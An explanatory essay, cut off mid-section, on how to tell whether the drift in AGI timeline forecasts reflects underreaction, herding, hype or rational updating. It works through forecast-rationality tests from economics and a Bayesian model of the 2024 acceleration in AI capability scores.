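# Underreaction, Herding and Hype in AGI Forecasts: How Their Time-Series Patterns Differ

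## What forecast drift is and three explanations for it

Forecast drift is a run of changes to a forecast that go mostly in one direction. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, are a large and much-discussed example. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, the median forecast in 2020 put AGI about 50 years away. In December 2024 the median was 2031. For this forecast, a system counts as AGI only if it meets four conditions, which include some general robotic ability. The median has since moved slightly later, to 2033 in February 2026, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

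Forecasts should change when the evidence does, but forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the change. If a forecaster expects next year's evidence to persuade her of an earlier date, she already has a reason to adopt that date today, and once she does, next year's change could go either way. Four years of dates moving earlier therefore look like a mistake that somebody could have corrected in 2020. People who think it was a mistake have offered three explanations: forecasters updated too slowly, copied one another, or got carried away by hype. But it is harder than it looks to establish whether there was a mistake at all.

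### Why a rational forecast has no predictable direction

A revision is the change in a forecast of the same event from one date to the next. A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so nobody can compute it until the question resolves. Inflation outcomes are published on a schedule, so economists can check whether forecast errors correlate with earlier revisions. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* explains that they should not if the forecasts are rational. AGI forecasts have no outcome yet, so only their revisions are available.

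What rationality requires of revisions follows from the law of total expectation:

E[X] = E[ E[X | Y] ]

Here X is the thing to forecast and Y is news that has not arrived yet. The left side is today's forecast. The right side is the average of all the forecasts she might hold after learning Y, each weighted by how likely she now thinks it is. For a yes-or-no event H, the expected value is just the probability, and if the news can take only two forms, E or not-E, the law becomes

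P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E)

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gave its name to the rule that today's probability must equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities. The average revision is therefore zero.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to AGI by 2035. She thinks it 80% likely that some model will pass a certain hard test this year, and a pass would raise her forecast to 35%. A failure must then lower it to 10%, so that the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, equals her current forecast (0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 10 = 30). The fall would be four times as large as the rise because it is a quarter as likely. Yudkowsky describes this trade-off, in which a good chance of weak evidence in one direction has to balance a small chance of strong evidence in the other.

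A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates the same law with a company that forecasts its February sales at New Year and again at the end of January. The lecturer then raises an apparent exception, which is that managers of big projects revise their cost estimates upwards more often than downwards. He explains that the first budgets were not true expected values because they contained some hidden bias. Forecasts of AGI dates may be biased in the same way. But revising upwards more often than downwards is not enough to show bias. The forecaster with the hard test does this too, and she obeys the law exactly. A violation requires an average revision different from zero, and estimating that average takes many cases.

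### How little a run of revisions proves

If rises and falls are equally likely, five revisions will all go the same way 1 time in 16, because the last four must each match the first and the chance of that is (1/2)^4. The AGI record from 2020 to early 2025, sampled once a year, contains about five revisions. A 1-in-16 result would be mild evidence even if someone had chosen the series in advance.

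People ask what went wrong with AGI forecasts because those forecasts moved, and someone who looks at twenty unrelated series has about a 73% chance of finding at least one with five consecutive moves in the same direction. Nor can anyone rerun the years after 2020 to see how often sensible forecasters would have drifted. Adding more AGI forecasters to the sample does not help much, because they were all watching the same models come out.

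The coin-flip calculation also assumes that revisions are symmetric, and often they are not. If 80/20 news arrived five times, there would be about a one-in-three chance that a rational forecaster revised upward every time. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a more extreme example. A politician has a 50% chance of getting through a long campaign without a gaffe, and he wins if he does and loses if he doesn't. Each day without a gaffe slightly raises a rational observer's forecast that he will win, so half the time the forecast climbs from 50% to 100% without ever falling.

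Gracia (2026), in *Follow the median*, makes this argument for economic series in general. When outcomes are skewed, one should expect to observe the median path rather than the mean path, so a series can look irrational even when the people behind it are behaving rationally.

This defence is weaker for AGI than it might seem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing about AI risk, suggests that people should generally expect to move towards the truth as evidence comes in. Someone who thinks an event unlikely should therefore expect to find it less and less likely, and repeated moves the other way are a warning sign. On this view, a forecaster who in 2020 gave AGI a small chance of arriving by 2031 would have expected mostly small downward steps, but her estimate mostly rose. This is only a tendency, since the forecaster at 30% above expected mostly rises, and Carlsmith makes an exception for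 some risks that depend on an earlier event. A person who thinks AGI is probable but a disaster after it is improbable can expect to become more worried first and less worried later.

The size of a change in a forecast is more informative than the number of steps it took. A rational forecaster who starts at probability p will reach a higher probability q in at most a fraction p/q of histories. If she reached q more often, the average of her later forecasts would exceed p. A climb from 5% to 50% should therefore happen at most one time in ten, but a climb from 20% to 50% can happen up to four times in ten, so it is little reason to suspect irrationality. Metaculus's median of 2031 means a 50% chance of AGI by 2031, so applying this bound requires the probability its users gave in 2020 to AGI by 2031. Their median was then 50 years away, which implies only that this probability was below 50%.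 The shift in the median date is therefore consistent with a climb from either 5% or 20%.

Augenblick and Rabin also offer a test for a whole series of probabilities, which adds up the squares of the revisions. For a rational forecaster whose question eventually resolves, the expected total is p(1 − p), where p is her starting probability. From 50%, that is 0.25, and a total above 2.69 would occur less than 5% of the time. The test can detect forecasters who keep changing their minds back and forth, but it misses steady drift, which adds so little to the total. Ten steps of five points each, from 50% to 100%, total 0.025, a tenth of the expected amount, and Augenblick and Rabin show that no single series can fail their test for moving too little.

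### Median dates do not obey the rule

Everything so far concerns probabilities, but the headline AGI figures are mostly median dates. A median date is the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Conservation of expected evidence holds for probabilities and means but not for medians.

Suppose a forecaster believes AI is on one of two tracks. She gives a 40% chance to a fast track, where AGI arrives in 2035, and 60% to a slow track, where it arrives in 2085. Next year she will learn which track AI is on.

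| | Today | If the track is fast (40%) | If the track is slow (60%) | Average after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of AGI by 2040 | 40% | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Mean date | 2065 | 2035 | 2085 | 2065 |
| Median date | 2085 | 2035 | 2085 | 2065 |

Her reasoning contains no error, and her probability and mean date behave as they should. But her median, which is 2085 today, can only stay the same or move earlier by next year, and she can work out that it will move 20 years earlier on average.

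A median date can also move much further than the beliefs behind it. If the evidence raises her probability of the fast track from 49% to 51%, her median jumps by half a century. Real forecasters spread their probabilities more smoothly across dates, so their medians jump less, but a fall of decades in a median is still a poor guide to how far anyone's beliefs moved.

Switching to mean dates does not fully solve the problem, because a forecaster who allows some chance that AGI never arrives has no finite mean date. Even when the mean exists, Augenblick and Rabin prove that any single series of expected values, however wild, can be highly likely under some rational model, because expected values alone do not show how much movement to expect. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much a rational forecaster should expect them to move. The safest way to study drift is therefore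 to convert dates into the probability of AGI by one fixed year, when forecasters have published enough to allow it.

Forecast dates also move later whenever time passes without the event, because each uneventful year rules out the earliest dates. A forecast that moves earlier does so despite this effect.

The rule also applies only to individual forecasters, and a Metaculus community median can move because different people submitted forecasts. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) follows named individuals for this reason.

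### Underreaction, herding and hype

Underreaction means revising a forecast by less than the news warrants and then catching up. Psychologists call it conservatism. Suppose that a new model ought to raise a forecaster's probability of AGI by some fixed year from 20% to 40%, and that each year she closes half of the remaining gap. Her forecasts run 30%, 35%, 37.5%. One piece of news has produced three upward revisions, each smaller than the last. The drift stops when she has caught up, and she has no overshoot to correct. *Is Metaculus slow to update* offers some evidence on whether Metaculus users do this in general. It compared day-to-day changes on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions and found, if anything, the reverse, since a forecast that rose one day tended to fall the next. Only the questions with the most predictions had a little momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1. This is evidence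 against underreaction over days, but it has little bearing on whether people took years to absorb what language models could do.

Herding means shifting a forecast towards other people's forecasts beyond what their information justifies. Some deference is sensible, since other people may know things, but too much keeps part of each person's own evidence out of the consensus (the group's mean or median). Suppose the forecaster in the earlier example is replaced by a crowd whose consensus is 20%. The new model privately convinces every member that 40% is right, but each reports the midpoint between that view and the last consensus. The consensus then moves to 30%, 35% and 37.5%, the same numbers as under underreaction, so telling the two explanations apart requires the individual forecasts. Metaculus users can herd because the site always displays the community median. The post on Metaculus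 updating includes an admission of both herding and slowness: when a neglected question reaches the front page, the writer's overdue update usually moves towards the crowd. Herding is still hard to show, because forecasters who never look at one another will also move together if they read the same news.

Hype is enthusiasm that pushes forecasts past what the evidence supports, so that they later reverse. If the model warrants 40%, the forecasts might run 35%, 50%, 60%, and then fall back to 40% as the excitement fades. The enthusiasm can come from founders who need investors, or from press coverage that favours the most startling dates. While forecasts are still rising, hype looks much like slow updating, so calling a rising series hype means predicting that it will reverse. A reversal doesn't prove there was hype, because a rational forecaster who gets disappointing news also moves back.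 Most of the forecasters in the 2026 visualization moved their forecasts to later dates during 2025, and all of those who updated in early 2026 moved them earlier again.

The table compares the patterns, with rational updating as the benchmark. In the herding row, "dispersion" means how far apart forecasters' central estimates are.

| Explanation | Successive revisions | Long-run reversal | Movement across forecasters | Response to news |
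|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underreaction | Same direction, shrinking as forecasters catch up | None | Each person lags separately, some more than others | Too small at first, with the rest arriving later |
| Herding | Same direction in the consensus | Only if the crowd followed a mistaken lead | Towards the consensus, so dispersion falls | Too little weight on one's own evidence, too much on other forecasts |
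| Hype | Same direction on the way up, opposite on the way down | Yes | Together, as enthusiasm spreads | Too large, with some movement on publicity alone |
| Rational updating | Average of zero, though runs still occur | None that anyone could predict | Together on shared news, otherwise separately | Full and immediate |

The same person can overreact to some evidence and underreact to other evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, ran a controlled experiment and also examined betting and financial markets. In each setting, people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones. If AGI forecasters do the same, they overreact to routine model releases and underreact to the rare results that should change their minds, and the median of their forecast dates reflects both errors.

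## Underreaction: adjusting too slowly to each piece of news

Evidence that people revise their beliefs too little goes back to the 1960s, when the American psychologist Ward Edwards and his colleagues gave people probability problems simple enough to have a calculable right answer. The Swiss technical university EPFL describes a typical one in its online entry on conservatism. One bookbag holds 700 red poker chips and 300 blue ones, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks one of the bags and draws a chip from it twelve times, putting the chip back after each draw. Eight of the chips drawn are red and four are blue. The participant then estimates the probability that this is the mostly red bag.

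Most people answered between 70% and 80%, but the right answer is 97%. A red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag as from the mostly blue one, and each blue chip cancels out one red. A surplus of four red chips therefore gives odds of (7/3)^4, or about 30 to 1, that the bag is the mostly red one. An answer of 70% would be right after a single red chip. Edwards summed up the research in *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968) by saying that opinions change in an orderly way, usually in proportion to what Bayes's theorem prescribes, but by too little.

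The size of the shortfall depends on how much each piece of evidence reveals. In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) found that participants were less conservative when each chip revealed less, but about equally conservative whatever the starting probabilities and however many chips they saw. This fits the contrast that Augenblick and colleagues later found between strong and weak signals.

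Psychologists disagreed about the cause. Participants may misjudge how much one chip reveals, or they may judge single chips well but combine them badly. They may also believe the probability is close to 97% but feel uncomfortable saying so, in which case only their answers are conservative.

Later critics questioned whether the participants were making a mistake. Bayes's theorem gives 97% only if the draws are honest and random, and participants in a psychology experiment have some reason to doubt that. But to justify an answer of 75%, a participant would have to believe, after seeing the chips, that there was about a 46% chance that the draws revealed nothing about the bag. Distrust is a better defence outside the laboratory, where a high benchmark score may mean that a model saw the questions during training, and a company's announcement may leave out the failures. A forecaster who adjusts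 less than such evidence would warrant at face value could be right to do so.

In other experiments, people made the opposite error. *Measuring Biases in Expectation Formation*, by Kučinskas and Peters, contrasts conservatism with work from the 1970s by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose participants neglected base rates and the reliability of their information. The bookbag experiments show that people can underreact to strong, plain evidence, but they don't establish that AGI forecasters did.

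Conservatism also differs from lateness. A conservative forecaster moves only when new evidence arrives, while a late one keeps moving after the news stops because she has not finished absorbing the old news. If the experimenter stops drawing chips, a conservative participant at 70% stays at 70%. If he continues, the mostly red bag keeps producing mostly red chips, and her estimate climbs towards a figure she should have reached long before. An onlooker who knew she was conservative could predict the climb, which violates conservation of expected evidence.

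### The partial-adjustment model

Economists often describe late adjustment with a partial-adjustment model. In each period the forecaster closes a fixed fraction λ of the gap between her previous forecast and the rational one:

F_t = F_{t−1} + λ(R_t − F_{t−1})

Here F_t is her forecast in period t, and R_t is the forecast a rational person with the same information would make. She adjusts at once if λ is 1 and never changes her forecast if λ is 0.

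Take a piece of news that ought to bring a forecaster's mean date for AGI forward by 10 years, from 2060 to 2050, and let λ be 0.3 a year. (The example uses a mean date because rational medians can drift.)

| Year | Forecast | Move that year | Years still to go | Years still to go ÷ move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2057.0 | 3.00 | 7.00 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 2054.9 | 2.10 | 4.90 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 2053.4 | 1.47 | 3.43 | 2.33 |

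Each move is 0.7 times the one before, and the distance still to go is always 2.33 times the latest move. Both relationships survive when fresh news arrives every year. Write r_t for the revision in period t and u_t for the change in the rational forecast, which nobody can predict. Then

r_t = (1 − λ) r_{t−1} + λ u_t

so successive revisions have a correlation of 1 − λ, or 0.7. The forecast error has two parts. One is the error in the rational forecast, which is unpredictable, and the other is the distance still to go, R_t − F_t. That distance equals the latest revision multiplied by (1 − λ)/λ, or 2.33. A regression of forecast errors on revisions would therefore have a slope of 2.33.

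The value of λ depends on the length of the period. A forecaster who closes 30% of a gap in a year closes about 0.1% of it in a day. If the gap is 10 years, she moves her date by less than four days each day, which the normal daily noise on a forecasting site would hide. The day-to-day reversals on Metaculus therefore do not rule out a lag of years.

### Testing revisions against earlier revisions

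Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed a test that uses only the forecasts themselves. He called a forecast efficient if it uses all the information available when the forecaster makes it. Outsiders rarely know what that information was, so he tested the weaker condition that forecasters make full use of their own past forecasts. If they do, their revisions should not be correlated with their earlier revisions. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation in 50 of them. The tests are probably not independent, since the same events can affect many economic forecasts at once, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided result.

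Forecasters may smooth their revisions on purpose. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, concluded that forecasters process new information slowly, in a pattern consistent with a dislike of looking inconsistent. If a forecaster cuts her growth estimate by three points in one month, she casts doubt on her previous estimate. Three cuts of one point each are less embarrassing, even if she could have made the full cut at the start.

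This smoothness makes forecasts late when the news is large. *There Will Be Growth in the Spring*, an article on recession forecasts, finds that the few recessions lasting more than a year take forecasters by surprise. Another article by the same author found that revisions to growth forecasts for 14 major economies from 1990 onwards were extremely smooth, so forecasters did not predict a recession until fairly late in the year in which it happened.

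Nordhaus's test suits AGI forecasts because it does not require an outcome, but it has little power when there are few revisions. With five annual revisions, the standard error of a correlation is roughly 0.45, so even an estimate of 0.7 would not differ significantly from zero. A correlation of 0.7 would be significant at the usual 5% level with about eight revisions, and a correlation of 0.1 with about 400.

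The usual formula for autocorrelation also misses some of the drift, because it subtracts the average revision before comparing each revision with the next, even though a rational forecaster's revisions should average zero. If the example is extended to five years, this formula gives a correlation of 0.37 instead of 0.7. A forecaster who moved her date two years earlier every year would have no measurable autocorrelation, because her revisions would never differ from their average. Regressing each revision on the previous one without a constant term avoids this problem.

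Averaging creates a false signal in the other direction. If an analyst takes yearly averages of a forecast that changes unpredictably from day to day, successive changes in those averages have a correlation of about 0.25. This looks like underreaction even when the forecaster adjusts fully to each piece of news. The correlation arises because news late in one year moves that year's average a little and the next year's average a lot. Applying Nordhaus's test to AGI forecasts from particular dates, rather than to averages, avoids this problem.

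Pooling several events helps when there are only a few forecasts of each, as *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) proposes. Pooling AGI forecasts for different years, or from different sites, would help less, because they all respond to the same model releases.

### Testing errors against revisions

When outcomes are available, economists can test for underreaction more directly. The economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko did so in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015) by estimating this regression:

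outcome − F_t = β₀ + β₁(F_t − F_{t−1}) + error term

The left side is the forecast error, and the bracket on the right contains the latest revision. If β₁ is positive, the outcome tends to lie further in the direction of the revision, which means the forecast moved too little. A negative β₁ means the forecast tended to move too far. Under the partial-adjustment model, β₁ equals (1 − λ)/λ, so the estimated slope gives an estimate of λ.

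They estimated a slope of 1.2 for year-ahead forecasts of American inflation, averaged across forecasters. That implies a λ of about 0.45 per quarter, so the average forecast would close half of any gap in three or four months. In an earlier paper, *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?*, Coibion and Gorodnichenko followed average forecasts after particular economic shocks and found that errors took six months to a year to halve. Both methods show a lag, but the estimated speeds differ, and a single λ is probably too simple.

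These results concern averages. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the regression on both average and individual forecasts. They used 22 series from two surveys of professional forecasters, each with about 40 contributors at a time, covering output, inflation, unemployment, interest rates and other variables. For the average forecasts, the slope was positive in 17 of the 22 series, indicating underreaction, and significantly so in nine at the 5% level. When they pooled the individual forecasts, the slope was negative in 14 series, indicating overreaction, and significantly so in eight.

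These four series from their results show how the two slopes can combine:

| Forecast variable | Consensus slope | Pooled individual slope |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| State and local government consumption | 0.63 | −0.43 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Federal government consumption | −0.43 | −0.59 |

The consensus forecast for nominal GDP should have moved about 50% more than it did, but the typical individual forecaster moved too far. Unemployment forecasts underreacted at both the consensus and individual levels, and federal spending forecasts overreacted at both.

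Mistakes in the data could produce a negative individual slope. If a forecaster means 2.5% and types 3.5%, her revision goes up by a point and her forecast error goes down by a point, which lowers the slope. Bordalo and colleagues checked for this by regressing the error at one horizon on the revision at another, so that a single mistake could not affect both variables. The slope was still negative. They also considered whether forecasters were smoothing their forecasts to protect their reputations. Smoothing should produce underreaction, especially in forecasts for the current quarter, but individuals overreacted in those forecasts too.

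Kučinskas and Peters, by contrast, found underreaction for up to a year in both individual and consensus inflation forecasts. They used forecasts from one of the same surveys but a different method, which measures how long an error persists after a surprise. If forecasters underreact to a rise in inflation, an unexpectedly high figure this quarter predicts another next quarter. Their finding does not flatly contradict the regression results, because neither of the two individual inflation slopes that Bordalo and colleagues estimated was significant at the 5% level. Individual overreaction is therefore a tendency across many variables and does not reliably predict how forecasters respond to news about any one of them.

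The regression can also fail to detect underreaction to a long trend. In one of the surveys, forecasts of the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds were on average 0.49 percentage points too high. Bordalo and colleagues think this is likely because interest rates fell for decades while forecasters adjusted only partially to the trend. Yet the consensus slope for this series was close to zero, at −0.02. The constant term β₀ absorbs any error that stays the same from quarter to quarter, so forecasters can lag behind a trend for decades without producing a positive slope.

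### How individuals overreact while their average underreacts

The contrast between individuals and averages arises when forecasters hold different pieces of the evidence. For example, a change in AI progress might warrant moving AGI dates 10 years earlier, but no forecaster observes the change directly. One has tried a new model on her own work, while another has heard something from a friend at a laboratory. The forecasters' private readings of the change average 10 years but vary widely, because the noise in them has four times the variance of real changes.

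A rational forecaster with only her own reading should move her date by a fifth of it, since only a fifth of the variation in readings reflects real changes. Suppose everyone moves by three-tenths instead, so that each overreacts by half. A forecaster whose reading is 30 years then moves her date by nine years instead of six. But the noise cancels in the average reading, which is 10 years, so the consensus moves by three years. The forecasters' combined evidence justified moving it by all 10.

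A regression would give a slope of −0.33 for these individual forecasts and +2.33 for their consensus. Bordalo and colleagues prove that this combination of signs appears whenever forecasters overreact moderately and their private information is noisy enough. They explain the overreaction with diagnostic expectations, a psychological model in which people overestimate the probability of outcomes that recent news has made more likely.

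Other crowds would produce the same three-year move. The table shows four of them, all responding to news worth 10 years.

| What the forecasters do | Consensus moves by | Consensus slope | Individual slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees the news and moves 3 years | 3 years | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 30 in 100 revisit their forecasts and move 10 years, and the rest do nothing | 3 years | 2.33 | 0 |
| Everyone has a noisy private reading and correctly moves by 0.3 of it | 3 years | 2.33 | 0 |
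| Everyone has a noisier private reading and moves by 0.3 of it when 0.2 would be right | 3 years | 2.33 | −0.33 |

The consensus alone is not enough to distinguish these three crowds. In the first, everyone updates too slowly. In the second, the people who revisit their forecasts update perfectly, and the consensus lags because others have not logged in. In the third, no one makes a mistake. An AGI series that consists of one median per month is consistent with all three, so a lagging median does not prove that individual forecasters update too slowly.

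The lag in the consensus still matters to readers of the forecasts, because in all four crowds they could in principle improve on the consensus by pushing it further in the direction it had just moved. In practice this has proved difficult. A 2023 study by Eva and Winkler, cited in Croushore's (2025) review of research on economic forecasts, found that results on predictable errors are not very robust and that nobody could have used them to improve forecasts in real time. If slopes estimated from decades of quarterly data aren't reliable enough to correct next quarter's forecast, it is hard to fault anyone for failing to correct AGI forecasts in 2020.

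Private evidence is also a weaker explanation for underreaction in AGI forecasts than in economic ones. Bordalo and colleagues show that the consensus underreacts less when more of the evidence is public, because forecasters miss less of what others know. They suggest that consensus forecasts of interest rates lag less than most others partly because everyone can see market prices. Similarly, anyone can read a benchmark result or try a released model. If AGI forecasters lagged as a group, inattention or real slowness to update would therefore be a more likely cause than private evidence, although people who see the same result can still disagree about what it means.

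### Comparing movement with uncertainty reduction

Augenblick and Rabin's test of squared revisions also works before a question resolves. It compares the sum of the squared revisions, which they call movement, with the reduction in the forecaster's uncertainty. They define uncertainty as π(1 − π), where π is the forecaster's probability. Uncertainty reduction is uncertainty at the start minus uncertainty at the end, so it is negative if the forecaster has become less certain.

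For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction over any stretch of time. The proof takes one line of algebra. If her probability goes from π to π′, then

movement − uncertainty reduction = (2π − 1)(π − π′)

She already knows π, and conservation of expected evidence says that π′ equals π on average. The right side therefore averages zero.

We can check this with the forecaster from Section 1, who gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance. She expects news to raise her estimate to 35% with probability 0.8 or lower it to 10% with probability 0.2. Her expected movement is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.20², which is 0.01. Her uncertainty is 0.21 today and will average 0.20 after the news, so the expected reduction is also 0.01. But the two are equal only on average. If she rises to 35%, her uncertainty increases to 0.2275, so her movement exceeds the reduction even though she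 updated correctly.

Too much movement suggests overreaction, and too little suggests underreaction. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who receive a series of equally informative signals and give each one too much or too little weight. When people underweighted the signals by raising each likelihood ratio to the power 0.75, movement was 0.73 times uncertainty reduction. When they overweighted them with a power of 1.25, it was 1.27 times. On the same scale, a participant in the bookbag experiment who answers 70% has used a power of 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin also found that people move too little when they cling to their initial view and discount whatever contradicts it, so too little movement can have causes other than underreaction.

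They then applied the test to real forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, made by more than 3,000 people. Movement was 20% greater than uncertainty reduction. Random noise in the reported probabilities can also inflate movement, but they calculate that the noise would have to be implausibly large to explain the whole excess. So the forecasters changed their minds too much on average, which is evidence against the assumption that people who make probability forecasts are generally too slow to update. But these events resolved within a few years, and forecasters could learn from their mistakes in a way that AGI forecasters can't.

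The test works poorly on the kind of drift in the AGI record. Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by some fixed year rises from 15% to 50% in five equal steps of seven points. Her movement is 5 × 0.07², or 0.0245. Her uncertainty rises from 0.1275 to 0.25, so uncertainty reduction is −0.1225. Movement exceeds uncertainty reduction by 0.147, which under the test is excess movement, the usual mark of overreaction. But all the steps go in the same direction, as they would if she were slowly catching up with old news.

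This is because, when π is below 50%, any rise makes (2π − 1)(π − π′) positive, whatever its cause. The test therefore measures whether forecasters tend to move towards 50%, the point of greatest uncertainty. Slow updating produces too little movement on average across all possible histories, and most forecasts that correctly start at 15% will fall towards zero. A steady climb from 15% is one of the less common histories, so the average is a poor guide to it.

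Whether a forecaster appears to underreact or overreact can even depend on which year the analyst picks. The same forecaster might have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by some later year, and the same news might have raised that figure to 85%, again in five steps of seven points. Her movement is again 0.0245, but her uncertainty has now fallen by 0.1225. She therefore appears to underreact in her forecasts for the later year and overreact in those for the earlier one, even though she is responding to the same news.

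Augenblick and Rabin say that other tests will do better than theirs at detecting drift towards one particular outcome. The simplest alternative is to check whether the average revision is zero. Either method needs many independent questions. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is to use their test only when total movement across all the forecasts in the data is at least 3. Reaching that total would take more than 120 climbs like the one from 15% to 50%.

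## Learning whether a faster trend will last

A forecaster who doesn't know whether a new pace of progress will last can reasonably be slow to change her forecasts. Suppose AI progress speeds up. Her AGI date will be too early if she projects the faster pace into the future and it fades, and too late if she ignores it and it lasts. She can sensibly count on part of the speed-up and adjust that part as evidence comes in. If the faster pace lasts, her dates will tend to move earlier step by step, just as they would if she were underreacting.

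### The acceleration of 2024

The research organisation Epoch AI maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each AI model a single score based on many benchmarks. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score so far grew by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards.

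The evidence for a change of pace was good but not overwhelming, even with data up to December 2025. A line with one bend fitted the 17 record-setting models better than a straight line, with a Bayes factor of 5.7. That would turn even odds into an 85% probability of a change. The 90% interval for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

Someone could accept that progress had sped up and still doubt that it would stay fast. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, the commenter Popst suggested that laboratories were scaling up expensive methods from a very low starting point. Such growth would slow once spending became hard to increase.

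Part of the speed-up might also have been a single jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability and found acceleration in three. Those three best fit a one-off jump with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, followed by a trend two to three times as fast as before. A one-off jump doesn't help predict next year's growth. By the end of February 2025, only two reasoning models had set a record on the ECI, too few to distinguish a jump from a trend.

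It was also unclear how general the speed-up was. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically. The fourth, based on programming tasks that allow only five attempts, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before reasoning models. The essay *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same size as the step from 115 to 130. If ECI points are not equal steps either, some of the acceleration may come from the choice of scale.

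### A forecaster who considers two trends

Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster thinks the ECI is equally likely to keep growing at 15 points a year or to slow back to 8. She therefore predicts growth of 11.5 points a year.

She expects this forecast to be 3.5 points too low if the fast trend holds and 3.5 points too high if the slow trend returns. These errors cancel on average, so the forecast is unbiased. But if the fast trend holds, her forecast will stay below it until she is certain it will last, because any weighted average of 15 and 8 is less than 15.

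After each new reading of growth, x, Bayes's theorem changes her odds on the fast trend as follows:

new log odds = old log odds + (15 − 8)/σ² × (x − 11.5)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a reading. A reading above 11.5 favours the fast trend and one below it favours the slow trend, but a reading counts for less when σ is larger.

Suppose she takes a reading every six months, expresses it as an annual rate, and assumes that σ is 5, which is roughly in line with the scatter in the ECI. Epoch AI gives a 90% prediction interval of about three points either side of the trend for the next record-setting model. This implies a standard deviation of about 2.6 points for the difference between two scores, or about 5 when doubled to an annual rate.

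If every reading were exactly 15, her probability of the fast trend would rise from 50% to 73%, 88% and then 95%, and her growth forecast would rise from 11.5 to 13.1, 14.1 and then 14.6. The revisions all go in the same direction and shrink as her forecast approaches 15, as they do under partial adjustment.

Real readings are less tidy. The table uses the growth of the best ECI score in Epoch's data of 1 September 2026.

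| Period | Measured growth (points a year) | Probability of fast trend at end of period | New growth forecast | Distance below 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 50% | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| January–June 2025 | 9.7 | 38% | 10.6 | 4.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 15.1 | 62% | 12.4 | 2.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 14.8 | 81% | 13.7 | 1.3 |

After 18 months, the forecaster still expects less growth than the fast trend implies. Her probability that the fast trend will last has risen from 50% to 81%, but a rational forecaster's probability can rise that much in up to 62% of histories, so the rise is not evidence of irrationality.

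Learning that AI is on the fast trend would also be enough to bring her AGI date forward. Nobody knows what ECI score would amount to AGI, but suppose it is 60 points above today's best. AI would reach that score in 4 years on the fast trend and 7.5 years on the slow one. Her mean estimate is 5.75 years if she gives the two trends even odds. Once she is sure of the fast trend, it falls to 4 years, which is 21 months earlier.

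How long a halfway forecast can be defended depends on the noise. The table treats the noise in each half-year as independent. But if the noise comes only from the scores of individual models, an unusually high score raises one half-year's reading and lowers the next, so the errors partly cancel. A forecaster who allowed for this would have been more than 95% sure of the fast trend by mid-2026. A halfway forecast was therefore easy to defend in early 2025 but much harder 18 months later.

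### A trend that can shift at any time

A forecaster may instead think that the trend can shift a little every year. Economists often model this with a Kalman filter, a method for estimating something that moves from noisy measurements. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, used one to study how economists recognised changes in the growth of American output per hour. The model has two equations:

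growth_t = g_t + ε_t

g_t = g_{t−1} + ν_t

Here g_t is the trend, ε_t is noise that affects a single year's growth, and ν_t is a lasting change in the trend. The forecaster sees growth but not its two parts. Her best estimate of the trend, ĝ_t, follows the rule

ĝ_t = ĝ_{t−1} + λ(growth_t − ĝ_{t−1})

This looks like partial adjustment, but here the rational forecast itself closes only part of the gap to the latest growth figure, because much of that gap is probably noise. The right value of λ depends on φ, the variance of the trend changes divided by the variance of the noise:

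λ = (φ/2) × (−1 + √(1 + 4/φ))

Edge and colleagues set λ at 0.115 a year, based on an earlier estimate from GDP data. This value implies that the variance of trend changes is about 1.5% of the variance of the noise. After a permanent shift in the trend, a forecaster with this λ would take nearly six years on average to recognise half of it, even with the best rule available.

### What happened with productivity forecasts

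American productivity growth slowed from about 3% a year in the mid-1960s to about 1.5% in the 1970s. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers repeatedly lowered its estimate of the trend, from 2.8% in 1970 to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Productivity growth then sped up in the mid-1990s, and forecasters were slow to recognise that too.

The table compares the Kalman filter's estimates of trend productivity growth with those from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in percent a year. The levels differ partly because the sources measure productivity differently, so the changes over time matter more.

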